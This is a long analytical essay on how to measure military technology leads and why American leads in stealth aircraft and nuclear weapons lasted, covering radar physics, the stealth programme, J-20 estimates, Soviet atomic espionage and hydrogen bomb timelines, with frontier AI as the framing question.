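# Why American leads in stealth aircraft, nuclear weapons design and submarine quieting lasted, and whether an AI lead would

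## What a technology lead is and how its length is measured

A military technology lead is a period in which one state has a working weapon, or a better version of one, that its rivals lack. American leads have varied widely in length. The monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, until the Soviet test of 1949. The F-117 is a stealth attack aircraft, whose shape and materials return very little energy to enemy radar, and no rival put a stealth aircraft into service until more than thirty years after it. American nuclear submarines stayed quieter than Soviet ones until the 1980s.

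Long leads are unusual. In *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich surveyed seven centuries of military change and found no prolonged monopoly in the last two. He wrote that major powers that can afford a new technology and understand how to use it fairly quickly "have it if they want it". His example is HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 whose main armament was all big guns. Germany responded at once, and by 1910 its own building programme had partly offset the British advantage. Krepinevich thought short leads could still be valuable. In 1940 Germany had a brief head start in combining tanks, aircraft and radio, and it beat France in six weeks.

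History would therefore suggest a lead of roughly four years, so a lead of thirty needs explaining. The question matters again because of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though even the value of an AI lead is in doubt. Weisiger (2025) argued in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that the gains from being first are easy to overstate.

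### Three lengths for one rivalry

There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how long a lead lasted. The *fielding gap* is the number of years between the leader fielding a weapon and a rival fielding a comparable one. *Matching time* is how long the rival takes to field a comparable weapon after deciding to match the leader's. The *working advantage* is the period in which the weapon remains effective against the defences it meets, whether or not anyone else owns one.

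In a hypothetical rivalry, the leader fields a new aircraft in year 0. The rival spends its money on missiles and tanks, and decides in year 15 that it wants such an aircraft too. In year 20 it deploys a sensor that detects the leader's aircraft well enough to shoot it down, and in year 27 it fields an aircraft of its own.

| Measure | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fielding gap | Year 0 | Year 27 | 27 years |
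| Matching time | Year 15 | Year 27 | 12 years |
| Working advantage | Year 0 | Year 20 | 20 years |

All of these figures are correct, so someone could quote 27 years to argue that the aircraft is nearly impossible to copy, or 12 to argue that a determined rival catches up. But 15 of the 27 years reflect the rival's budget rather than the difficulty of the engineering. For the last seven years of the lead, the leader still has the only such aircraft, but it no longer does its job.

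Even the date a technology was "put into service" can be disputed. In *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), the historian Westwick puts the F-117's deployment five years before the Pentagon disclosed it in November 1988, so in 1983. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, use 1987 in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), a four-year difference that is as long as the whole American atomic monopoly.

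The rival's decision is harder still to date. Governments seldom announce it, and a programme can grow out of years of small studies, or be cancelled and revived. A rival can also know about a weapon without having decided to match it. According to Westwick, the Soviet Union learned of American stealth research by 1975, long before any stealth aircraft was in service. A rival that acts on such early knowledge can start before year 0, and then its matching time is longer than the fielding gap. If a rival never decides to match the weapon, it has no matching time. If it has decided but not yet fielded anything, the time elapsed since its decision is only a lower bound.

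The working advantage rarely ends on a specific date, because sensors improve gradually. An aircraft's radar cross-section measures, in square metres, how strongly it returns radar energy to the receiver, and the distance at which a radar can detect the aircraft varies with the fourth root of that number. The American stealth programme set out to cut detection distance by a factor of 10, which, as Westwick explains, meant cutting the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. Detection distance also varies with the fourth root of the radar's sensitivity, so a radar sixteen times as sensitive detects the same aircraft at twice the distance. If an old radar detected a stealthy aircraft at 20 kilometres and an ordinary one at 200, the better radar would detect them at 40 and 400. The stealthy aircraft would still be detected at only a tenth of the distance, but whether it could still do its job would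 depend on how close it had to fly to the radar. "Year 20" in the invented example stands for a judgement of that kind.

### Monopoly and qualitative lead

A state has a monopoly when it alone has a kind of weapon. It has a qualitative lead when its rival also has the weapon but the state's version performs better. A qualitative lead can remain after a monopoly ends. The first Soviet nuclear test ended the American monopoly, but American laboratories held advantages in warhead design for longer. Both navies had nuclear submarines, so their long contest over noise was about a qualitative lead.

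The length of a monopoly is fairly easy to measure, although people dispute the dates. A qualitative lead requires a scale of performance, and can then be measured both in performance and in years. For submarines, the scale can be radiated noise, the sound a boat puts into the water, which engineers express in decibels. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that the leader's boats radiate 140 decibels in year 0, improve steadily to 120 by year 20, and then stay there. The rival reaches 125 in year 30. It is then fifteen years behind, because the leader reached 125 in year 15, even though a gap of five decibels sounds small. The gap in performance is also larger than it sounds, because decibels are logarithmic and five of them amount to roughly three times the acoustic power.

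Scholars have disagreed about how much a shortfall matters. The political scientist Robert Farley pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everybody else. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat that second place may be worth comparatively little in what they call a "hider-seeker" competition, where aircraft and submarines try to escape detection by radar and sonar. They argued that very small defects, such as a couple of imperfectly tightened fasteners, can give the hider away, and that better signal processing keeps raising the standard. This is persuasive for a contest against the best-equipped opponent, but a second-best stealth aircraft might do very well against a country with old radars.

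### What might make a lead last

Most explanations of the long American leads draw on the same short list of causes. Each is a claim that evidence could count against.

Secrecy is the obvious explanation for a lasting lead. The Pentagon ran stealth from 1976 as a special access program, which limits who may know of it more tightly than ordinary classified work does. If secrecy sustained a lead, the lead should shrink when the secrets get out, so a leak that doesn't shrink it is evidence that something else was holding the rival back.

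Another candidate is the structure of the market. A *monopsony*, a market with one buyer, can slow the spread of a weapons technology. When a national government is the only customer, it can forbid sales to anyone else, and no civilian industry grows up from which a rival could buy parts or hire engineers. A monopsony can still have several suppliers, and Lockheed and Northrop competed fiercely over stealth for the same customer. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), argues that advances rooted exclusively in military research are generally harder to mimic, and that commercially driven ones spread faster. He adds that the pace also depends on what each unit costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it. A weapon with a single buyer can therefore still spread quickly if it is cheap and easy to adopt.

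A lead can also lie in the industry that makes the technology. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the Gillis dispute a common assumption in international relations, the "advantage of backwardness", which holds that latecomers catch up cheaply by borrowing the leader's research. They argue that weapons have become so much more complex since the late nineteenth century, and their production so specialized, that the best ones are now harder to copy, despite globalization and better communications. Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, concludes from this that industrial espionage and reverse engineering yield much less than they once did.

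That can be true even if Krepinevich was right that the advantages of military revolutions are "increasingly short-lived". He was counting the time before competitors "copy or offset" an advantage, and they can offset it without copying it. A rival could find a cheap countermeasure in five years and still need twenty-five to build the weapon itself. The weapon's working advantage would then be short, even though the rival took decades to match it.

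Specialized industry overlaps with *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgement that people learn by practice and from one another, and that documents do not fully convey. A welder can tell from the look of a seam that it will hold, but could not write down everything behind that judgement. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes such knowledge as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams". Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of its opposite, explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store, copy and pass on without meeting. Factories and tacit knowledge are hard to separate in practice, but in principle a rival could buy a machine tool and still lack the skill that comes from twenty years of using it.

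Tacit knowledge appeals to a leader because it seems hard to steal. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* quotes the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." If that is right, stolen documents should help a rival little, while experienced people who join the rival should help a good deal. But tacit knowledge protects a leader only while the leader keeps practising, because skill that lives in people can die with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and no new designers learned the craft, nuclear weapons would be, in an important though qualified sense, "uninvented".

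A country that conducted many nuclear tests before political limits restricted testing has a limited advantage over latecomers, who cannot easily gather the same data. Old data helps only with questions similar to those the tests were designed to answer, and a rival may find that a few tests of its own are enough for the warheads it wants.

The last possible explanation is that rivals spent their money on something else. Krepinevich found that most great powers specialized between the world wars: Germany in mechanized land warfare, Japan in naval aviation and amphibious landings, and Britain in strategic bombing and air defence. Only the United States could afford to compete in nearly everything. The fact that another country didn't build a weapon therefore doesn't prove that it couldn't. A long fielding gap is equally consistent with a weapon that rivals couldn't copy and one they didn't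 much want, so it is useful to establish when a rival decided to build the weapon, even though that date is hard to find.

### Why three lasting leads cannot settle the matter

Researchers study stealth, warhead design and submarine quieting because the leads in them lasted, which makes them a poor sample for finding out what makes leads last. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Geddes (1990) explained this problem with an example from economics.

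Scholars of development had noticed that the governments of five fast-growing economies, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all kept labour unions weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free, to 4, where they were illegal or wholly under control, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, differences in repression accounted statistically for 56 per cent of the differences in growth. Across the developing world the figure fell to 7 per cent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often, which earlier scholars had missed because they had not looked at those countries. Geddes cautioned that so simple a test did not refute the theory, but it did show that the original evidence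 had never supported it.

All three American programmes were secret and had the government as their only buyer, but the same is true of many weapons that spread without much delay. Farley made a related complaint about the Gillis' work in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019). He wrote that their argument fits weapons that draw on a wide range of advanced industries but explains little about cruise and ballistic missiles, which many industrialized countries can obtain. Governments are also the only buyers of those missiles, so having a single buyer cannot be enough to make a lead last.

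The Gillis tried to avoid the trap by comparing a successful imitation with an unsuccessful one. Germany quickly imitated the Dreadnought, while China's imitation of the F-22, an American stealth fighter, was slow and incomplete. Farley objected that the Dreadnought was easy to copy because it mostly rearranged existing technologies, not because of its date. In the first article of their reply in The Diplomat, the Gillis answered that the ship depended on components that were new or still under development, including steam turbines and fire control (the machinery for aiming guns at long range), and that the F-22 was largely a refinement of earlier aircraft. Their reply weakens the objection, but the effect of growing complexity is still hard to isolate because two cases a century apart differ in many other ways.

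Another remedy is to look for variation within each case. Geddes allows that a sample chosen for its outcome can still explain differences among the chosen cases, and David Collier and James Mahoney note in *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes over selection bias are often about how to define the outcome and what to compare. The three leads do not vary if the outcome is whether a lead lasted, but they vary a lot if it is how many years a particular advantage held. The American nuclear establishment, with the same government as its customer throughout, lost its monopoly in four years but kept an edge in design for longer. The submarine lead narrowed in the 1980s although the Navy was still the only buyer. News of stealth reached Moscow almost at the start, but no Soviet stealth aircraft followed. These leaks and failures are the closest the three histories come to Geddes's slow-growing countries.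 A condition that was present both while an advantage held and when it collapsed may have been necessary for keeping the advantage, but it cannot have been sufficient.

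## How long the American lead in stealth aircraft lasted

The American F-117 entered service about 33 years before the J-20, China's first stealth fighter. The F-22, which does much the same job as the J-20, entered service only 11 years before it, and the B-2 bomber still has no foreign counterpart. Each of these comparisons is a fair description of the American lead in stealth, and choosing among them requires some understanding of how stealth affects radar.

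### Why detection distance varies with the fourth root

A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and listens for the part that an aircraft returns. The pulse spreads as it travels. At twice the distance it covers four times the area, so the aircraft intercepts a quarter as much energy. The echo spreads in the same way on the return trip, so the receiver picks up a quarter of that quarter, or one sixteenth. The power of the echo therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance:

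$$P_r \propto \frac{P_t\,\sigma}{R^4}$$

Here $P_r$ is the power the radar receives, $P_t$ the power it transmits, $\sigma$ the aircraft's radar cross-section and $R$ the distance. A radar needs some minimum $P_r$ to pick the echo out of the background noise. Fixing $P_r$ at that minimum and solving for distance gives

$$R_{\max} \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

If a radar detects an ordinary aircraft at 400 kilometres, the stealth programme's goal of a 10,000-fold cut in radar cross-section would reduce that distance to 40 kilometres. Smaller cuts help less than one might expect. The warning times below assume that the aircraft flies straight at the radar at 900 kilometres an hour.

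| Cut in cross-section | Detection distance | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 km | 27 minutes |
| 10-fold | 225 km | 15 minutes |
| 100-fold | 126 km | 8 minutes |
| 1,000-fold | 71 km | 5 minutes |
| 10,000-fold | 40 km | under 3 minutes |

The area a radar covers varies with the square of its range, so cutting the range to a tenth cuts the area to a hundredth. A chain of radars whose coverage used to overlap then has wide gaps. Engineers call stealth aircraft *low observable*, which is a more accurate term because radar still detects them, but much later.

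Most of the reduction comes from shape. A flat plate that squarely faces the radar reflects the waves straight back, but tilting it sends most of the energy in another direction. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle, such as an upright tail fin and a wing, send waves back towards the radar from a wide range of angles. Designers therefore slope the fins, line up the edges of wings and doors so that they reflect in only a few directions, place weapons inside the body, and hide the front of the engines. An aircraft's radar cross-section still varies with the radar's wavelength and the direction it views the aircraft from. The aircraft can return very little to a radar ahead of it and far more to one at its side.

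Absorbing materials turn part of the incoming radar energy into heat. They can't make an aircraft stealthy on their own. A hypothetical coating that absorbed 99 per cent of the energy would cut the cross-section a hundredfold, but the radar in the example would still detect the aircraft at 126 kilometres. American engineers had worked on such materials since the Second World War, and Lockheed used them on its SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft, but Westwick judges that shape mattered more.

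### From radar physics to the F-117 and the B-2

Physicists were studying how shapes scatter radar waves long before anyone tried to build a stealth aircraft. In the 1950s the Air Force began to fund this research in earnest, notably at university laboratories in Michigan and Ohio. The physicists started with plates, cylinders and cones because the mathematics was manageable. This work suited re-entry vehicles, the casings that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, which became its first practical application in the 1960s. The Air Force also built a test range at White Sands in New Mexico, where antennas could measure very faint echoes from model aircraft. Northrop set up a radar physics group in the early 1960s with its own discretionary money. According to Westwick, military managers thought that radar was important in war and that they would benefit from understanding it better,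 but they did not expect a breakthrough like stealth.

By the early 1970s the United States needed aircraft that were harder for radar to detect, because Soviet-made air defences had destroyed many American-made attack aircraft in Vietnam and in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. Computers had become cheap and powerful enough to treat an aircraft as a collection of simple shapes and calculate how it would scatter radar waves, with the help of a theory that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly. In 1974 the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, began the stealth programme. They had Lockheed and Northrop compete for it.

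Lockheed won the first contest after putting its radar experts in charge of the design. Veterans of the Skunk Works, its division for secret aircraft, had insisted that aerodynamics come first, and that view had suppressed earlier stealth work there. Aerodynamicists kept more influence at Northrop, so its entry was a compromise between aerodynamics and stealth. Lockheed's prototype, Have Blue, first flew in late 1977, 20 months after the contract. The F-117 that followed took 31 months from contract to first flight. Both aircraft had flat, faceted surfaces that made them unstable, so a computer had to correct the controls faster than a pilot could.

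Northrop received a smaller contract to build a single surveillance aircraft, Tacit Blue. DARPA kept the two firms' teams apart, but its managers liked Lockheed's proposal for a flying wing (an aircraft with no separate body) and hinted at it to Northrop. Northrop didn't use the idea on Tacit Blue, but it did on the B-2 bomber, whose contract it won in 1981. Its aerodynamicists preferred curved surfaces, which had hurt the firm in the first contest but helped with the B-2, because a bomber has to fly long distances efficiently.

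### Dates and fielding gaps

The dates below are when the armed forces declared each aircraft ready, where they did so. The J-35 is China's second stealth fighter and is smaller than the J-20. Its service date is approximate.

| Aircraft | Country | First flight | Entry into service |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | United States | 1981 | 1983 |
| B-2 | United States | 1989 | 1997 (first delivery 1993) |
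| F-22 | United States | 1997 | 2005 |
| F-35 | United States | 2006 | 2015 |
| Su-57 | Russia | 2010 | 2020 |
| J-20 | China | 2011 | 2016 |
| J-35 | China | 2012 (demonstrator), 2021 (naval version) | about 2025 |

Some of these dates are open to argument. The Gillis, in The Diplomat, put the B-2's entry into service in 1989, but that is the year it first flew. *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) dates the J-20's entry into service to late 2016, while other writers give 2017.

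| Comparison | Period | Fielding gap |
|---|---|---|
| F-117 to J-20 | 1983 to 2016 | 33 years |
| F-117 to J-20, with the Gillis' date for the F-117 | 1987 to 2016 | 29 years |
| F-117 to Su-57 | 1983 to 2020 | 37 years |
| F-22 to J-20 | 2005 to 2016 | 11 years |
| F-35 to J-35 | 2015 to about 2025 | about 10 years |
| B-2 to a foreign stealth bomber | 1997 to no date yet | at least 29 years |

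The 33-year figure is the gap between the first stealth aircraft on each side, but the two aircraft did different jobs. The F-117 attacked ground targets and could not fight other aircraft. The J-20 is a fighter, and the Gillis wrote in 2019 that it could not yet attack ground targets. The F-22 is closer to the J-20 in purpose, but the 11-year figure is valid only if the two are comparable in quality, which the Gillis deny. If they are right, the F-22's lead had reached 21 years by late 2026 and had not ended.

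Most of China's delay in fielding a stealth aircraft came before the first flight. The J-20 first flew about thirty years after the F-117, then took less than six years to enter service, compared with roughly eight for the F-22 and nearly eleven for the Su-57. These intervals are approximate because air forces differ in what they mean by "service".

Gargagliano (2025) gives a larger figure in *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat*, writing that the United States introduced its first stealth aircraft, which he identifies as the F-117, "more than four decades" before China did. The dates don't support this, because he puts the J-20's fielding in 2017, 34 years after the F-117's. Counting from Have Blue's first flight gives about 40 years. Only a count from the programme's start in 1974 clearly exceeds 40, and it compares the start of American development with the end of Chinese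 development.

Gargagliano counts 12 years from the F-22 to the J-20, which treats the J-20 as a stealth aircraft. If it isn't one, the gap was about 42 years when he wrote and had not closed, and his claim could stand. He leans towards this view later in the article, arguing that Russia and China have no proven stealth aircraft to test their own designs and radars against, and that their aircraft are "low-observable" rather than "true stealth". But he also accepts that their engineers have designed airframes with a low radar cross-section and that this can be measured, and low observability is all that engineers ordinarily mean by stealth. American stealth aircraft have combat experience and Chinese ones don't, but that is better evidence about a working advantage than about who has the technology.

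### What outsiders know about the J-20

No outside party appears to have published a measurement of the J-20's radar cross-section. Gargagliano suggests that it is "plausibly" that of a Super Hornet, an American naval fighter with only limited stealth features. An analyst can build a computer model of the J-20 from photographs and calculate how its shape scatters radar waves, but the result is notional because photographs don't show how well the coatings absorb radar energy or how closely the panels fit. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) notes that China closely guards the composition and performance of its coatings.

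A radar that would detect the J-20 at 200 kilometres if Gargagliano's guess were right would detect it at only 63 kilometres if the true cross-section were a hundred times smaller. Outsiders have been no better at estimating the cross-sections of American aircraft. Westwick reports that published estimates for the B-2 ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre, a 47-fold difference in detection distance.

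The J-20's visible features are weaker evidence. It has canards (small wings ahead of the main ones), which the Gillis consider a less stealthy design. They think China may have chosen it because Chinese flight-control software could not manage a stealthier but less stable shape. General Kenneth Wilsbach, then head of American air forces in the Pacific, said in 2022 that the J-20 was not "anything to lose a lot of sleep over", but added that the Air Force had had little chance to assess it.

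More is known about the J-20's engines. Early J-20s flew with derivatives of the Russian AL-31, which China later replaced with its own WS-10 series. China is also developing a more powerful engine, the WS-15, so that the aircraft can cruise faster than sound without afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. The WS-15 is reportedly meant to produce 40,000 pounds of thrust, compared with 32,000 to 35,000 for the strongest WS-10s. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023. But when the upgraded J-20A rehearsed for the Zhuhai airshow on 4 December 2026, the two aircraft that Newdick identified still had WS-10-series engines. He suggests that the WS-15 may have problems, or that China may consider the later WS-10s good enough.

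The J-20 fleet has grown quickly. Western sources estimated about 50 aircraft at the end of 2019. Janes' *Special report china inducts additional J-20 stealth fighters* reports, from satellite images, that 12 air brigades had J-20s in May 2024, up from at least eight the previous July. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, put the fleet at around 300 in late 2025 and output at about 120 a year. The Chinese-military specialist Andreas Rupprecht told Newdick that China had probably received about 500 by mid-2026.

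Those last two estimates are hard to reconcile. Rupprecht himself spotted what appeared to be the 300th airframe in September 2025, so a total of 500 by the following summer implies production of roughly 240 a year, twice RUSI's rate. At 120 a year, the total would be nearer 400. Output may have risen, since FlightGlobal reported in March 2026 that satellite images show about 278,700 square metres of manufacturing space added since 2021 at the Chengdu plant that assembles the J-20. A total between 400 and 500 seems reasonable.

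Either total is more than double the American F-22 fleet of 185, of which 143 are assigned to combat units. The United States also has a large fleet of F-35s. Gargagliano wrote in 2025 that F-22s and F-35s would outnumber J-20s by four to one in a Pacific war. Outnumbering even 400 J-20s by that ratio would take 1,600 aircraft, far more than the American services own, and the aircraft they do own could not all be in the Pacific. Brigadier General Doug Wickert of the US Air Force predicted in early 2025 that by 2027 China would have five fifth-generation fighters (a category that includes the F-22, F-35 and J-20) for every three the United States stationed west of the international date line.

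Russia is much further behind in numbers. In mid-2025, Gargagliano counted just over 20 delivered Su-57s after a three-decade programme, and he considers their engines a generation old. RUSI's *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends* had concluded in 2020 that China was pulling ahead of Russia in most technical aspects of combat aircraft.

### Bombers and the next generation in late 2026

The American lead in stealth bombers has lasted longest without interruption. China has been working on one, the H-20, for years, but it had still not appeared at the start of 2026, according to The Strategist's *Big Chinese drones, European fighters*. It was also not among the aircraft that China's air force named for flying displays at Zhuhai that December, according to *China’s J-20A stealth fighter to make first airshow performance* (Li, 2026).

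China has uncrewed stealthy flying wings. In November 2026 it publicly showed the GJ-11, a combat drone, carrying out a live-fire strike and operating with J-20s, according to *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026). Photographs also show a much larger drone, known to outsiders as the GJ-X, with an estimated span of 42 metres. If an aircraft of that size entered service as a long-range bomber, whether it ended the B-2's monopoly would depend on whether an uncrewed bomber counts as comparable to the B-2.

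The United States is close to fielding its second stealth bomber, Northrop's B-21. It first flew in November 2023, and a second aircraft joined the flight tests in 2025. Cook (2026) reported in *New US B-21 Raider stealth bomber passes major weapons milestone* that a B-21 released a weapon during a test flight in early November 2026. The Air Force wants at least 100 B-21s and expects the first operational aircraft at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota in 2027. Stassis (2026) puts the eventual production rate at about seven a year in *B-21 Raiders set to be ‘on the ramp’ at Ellsworth Air Force*.

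It is less clear which country is ahead on the fighters that will follow the F-22 and J-20. Two new Chinese designs, including the large tailless J-36, were seen flying in late 2024, and both were still in development in 2026. The American equivalent is Boeing's F-47. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What Are Chinese Media Outlets Saying About the F-47?*, the Air Force plans to buy more than 185. In 2025 the Air Force said it was aiming for a first flight in 2028, but also that experimental aircraft for the programme had been flying in secret for about five years. China was the first to show such an aircraft in flight, but neither country has one in service.

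## The short nuclear monopoly and the longer lead in warhead design

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks, from the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet project was behind its own schedule. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet project, says that Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, had first given 1947 as the date.

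Stalin's decision to match the American bomb can be dated to 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when he signed a decree that turned a small research project into a crash programme. He had approved the project in September 1942, but Holloway estimates that it still employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and nine days after the decree, so the crash programme was under way for nearly all of the American monopoly. Matching the bomb took almost seven years if counted from the 1942 approval.

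The Soviet Union had usable atomic bombs about six years after the United States did. This gap was longer than the monopoly because a successful test does not put a weapon into service. The United States used two atomic bombs within a month of its first test. The Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable bombs by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, according to Burr (2009) of the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

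### Physics, uranium and state power

Soviet physicists already understood much of the science. In 1939 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton began publishing on nuclear chain reactions, and by 1941 they had calculated that a bomb would need little enough uranium to be practical. They relied on an openly published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain. Peierls's own calculations based on the same paper persuaded the British government to take the bomb seriously. The German invasion stopped the Soviet work in June 1941, but the country still had these physicists after the war.

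Hiroshima then showed that a bomb would work, which had been the largest uncertainty. The remaining problems were mostly industrial. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), had secretly bought up 97 per cent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Uranium, which most people had thought was rare, turned out to be fairly plentiful once governments looked for it, so the American hold on supplies slowed the Soviet project but did not stop it.

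The Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war when Stalin told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the project in 1951. About 200,000 of them were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany, over 100,000 were prospecting and mining inside the Soviet Union, and another 200,000 worked in construction. Gordin thinks this is where American forecasters went wrong. In his account, Groves correctly identified the obstacles, including the uranium shortage and the ruined industry, but did not allow for a dictator who could force an impoverished population to make the sacrifices needed to overcome them.

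### What the spies saved

The most important Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with the British mission. He worked on uranium separation in New York and then, from August 1944 to June 1946, on the bomb at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. He gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb used on Nagasaki. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied that bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly.

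Estimates of the time saved are fairly close together:

- The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) put it at 18 months as a minimum.
- Burr, drawing on Holloway's research, gives "a year or two".
- The Federation of American Scientists mentions about two years, "according to some estimates".

These numbers are less certain than their agreement suggests. The committee reasoned that if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviet Union learned by the end of 1945, their own project would have been at least 18 months further along. That estimates how much time the information would have saved a country with plenty of uranium. The committee's list of spies was also imperfect. It included Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who fled east in 1950, without proof that he had passed on anything before then. The committee did not know about Theodore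 Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, or the engineer Oscar Seborer. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reported that two historians had only recently uncovered Seborer's role.

The Soviet timeline gives a better check. Fuchs's information on uranium separation cannot have brought the 1949 test forward, because Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. His description of the plutonium bomb could have, but only if the design was holding up the test. Plutonium was also late, because engineers had to shut down the first production reactor for a year. In September 1951, two years after testing the copy, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design with nearly twice the yield. Its designers might have finished sooner if they had not worked on the copy first, so two years seems a reasonable upper limit on the time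 the stolen design saved.

Without espionage, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years. Other windfalls saved the Soviet Union about as much time. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor.

Having the secrets was not enough to start a serious programme. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Later, Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that he was reading stolen documents. He instead suggested promising lines of research at meetings, and the physicists did the work independently, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). This protected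 the spies, but it must have used up some of the time their information had saved.

Britain had scientists at Los Alamos, and Fuchs himself worked for its programme after the war. A 1946 American law ended the wartime cooperation, and the British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952, five years and nine months later. Dennis points out in *The Less Apparent Component* that both Britain and the Soviet Union had trouble reproducing the American bomb. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union despite having fuller access to the people who had built that bomb, which suggests that priority and resources mattered at least as much as information.

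### Five hydrogen bombs

The Soviet test also set off a contest to build the hydrogen bomb, which gets part of its energy from the fusion of light atoms and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942 without much urgency. After the Soviet test, a small group of American scientists and administrators began to press for the hydrogen bomb as a way of preserving American superiority, according to Wellerstein (2026) in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*. The energy a bomb releases, or its *yield*, is measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons).

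The table uses each country's first hydrogen bomb test of at least one megaton.

| Country | First atomic test | First megaton hydrogen test | Interval | Years behind the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months | 3 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month | 5 |
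| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months | 14.6 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months | 15.8 |

China and France lagged so long mostly because they started late. Neither had even an atomic bomb in 1952, when the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb. China went from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test in less than three years, the shortest interval of the five countries. France tested an atomic bomb more than four years before China did, but tested a hydrogen bomb 14 months after China.

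The American lead in hydrogen bombs is better measured as three years, from the ten-megaton test of 1952 to the Soviet 1.6-megaton test of November 1955. The 1955 device used a principle equivalent to the American one, which allowed much larger weapons. Many accounts date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to August 1953, which would make the gap nine months. The device tested that month did use fusion, but it worked on a different principle, yielded only about 400 kilotons, and could not be scaled up indefinitely.

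On the other hand, the device the United States tested in 1952 was a ground installation that no aircraft could have carried. The Soviet Union tested its 1955 bomb by dropping it from an aircraft, and the United States did not test a hydrogen bomb this way until May 1956. By then the United States had been stockpiling hydrogen bombs for about two years, so the Soviet Union was first only in dropping one from an aircraft.

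Soviet indifference can't explain the three-year gap, because the two countries committed themselves at almost the same time. Both had done earlier studies, but President Truman announced his decision at the end of January 1950, and Stalin signed the Soviet decrees in late February. The United States reached its first full test in two years and nine months, and the Soviet Union in five years and nine months.

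Espionage seems to have helped less this time. Fuchs passed on an early American concept in 1948, but Soviet officials gave it to Zeldovich's group rather than to the group that included Andrei Sakharov, whose idea became the 1953 device. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet leaders did not know how powerful the 1952 American test had been, or even whether it was thermonuclear. The Soviets probably did not steal the principle behind their 1955 test either, because just before it senior scientists and officials wrote to the leadership that they did not know whether the Americans had found the same principle, though they thought it likely.

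### Yield for a given weight

After 1955 both countries could make a bomb of almost any power, and the competition moved to fitting that power into a small package. The simplest public measure is the *yield-to-weight ratio*, in kilotons per kilogram. An outsider can calculate it without knowing anything about the inside of the weapon. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, gives figures for the Nagasaki bomb and for the W76, a warhead that the US Navy has carried on its Trident submarine missiles since the late 1970s:

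$$\text{Nagasaki bomb: } \frac{20\ \text{kt}}{4{,}700\ \text{kg}} \approx 0.0043\ \text{kt/kg}$$

$$\text{W76: } \frac{100\ \text{kt}}{164\ \text{kg}} \approx 0.61\ \text{kt/kg}$$

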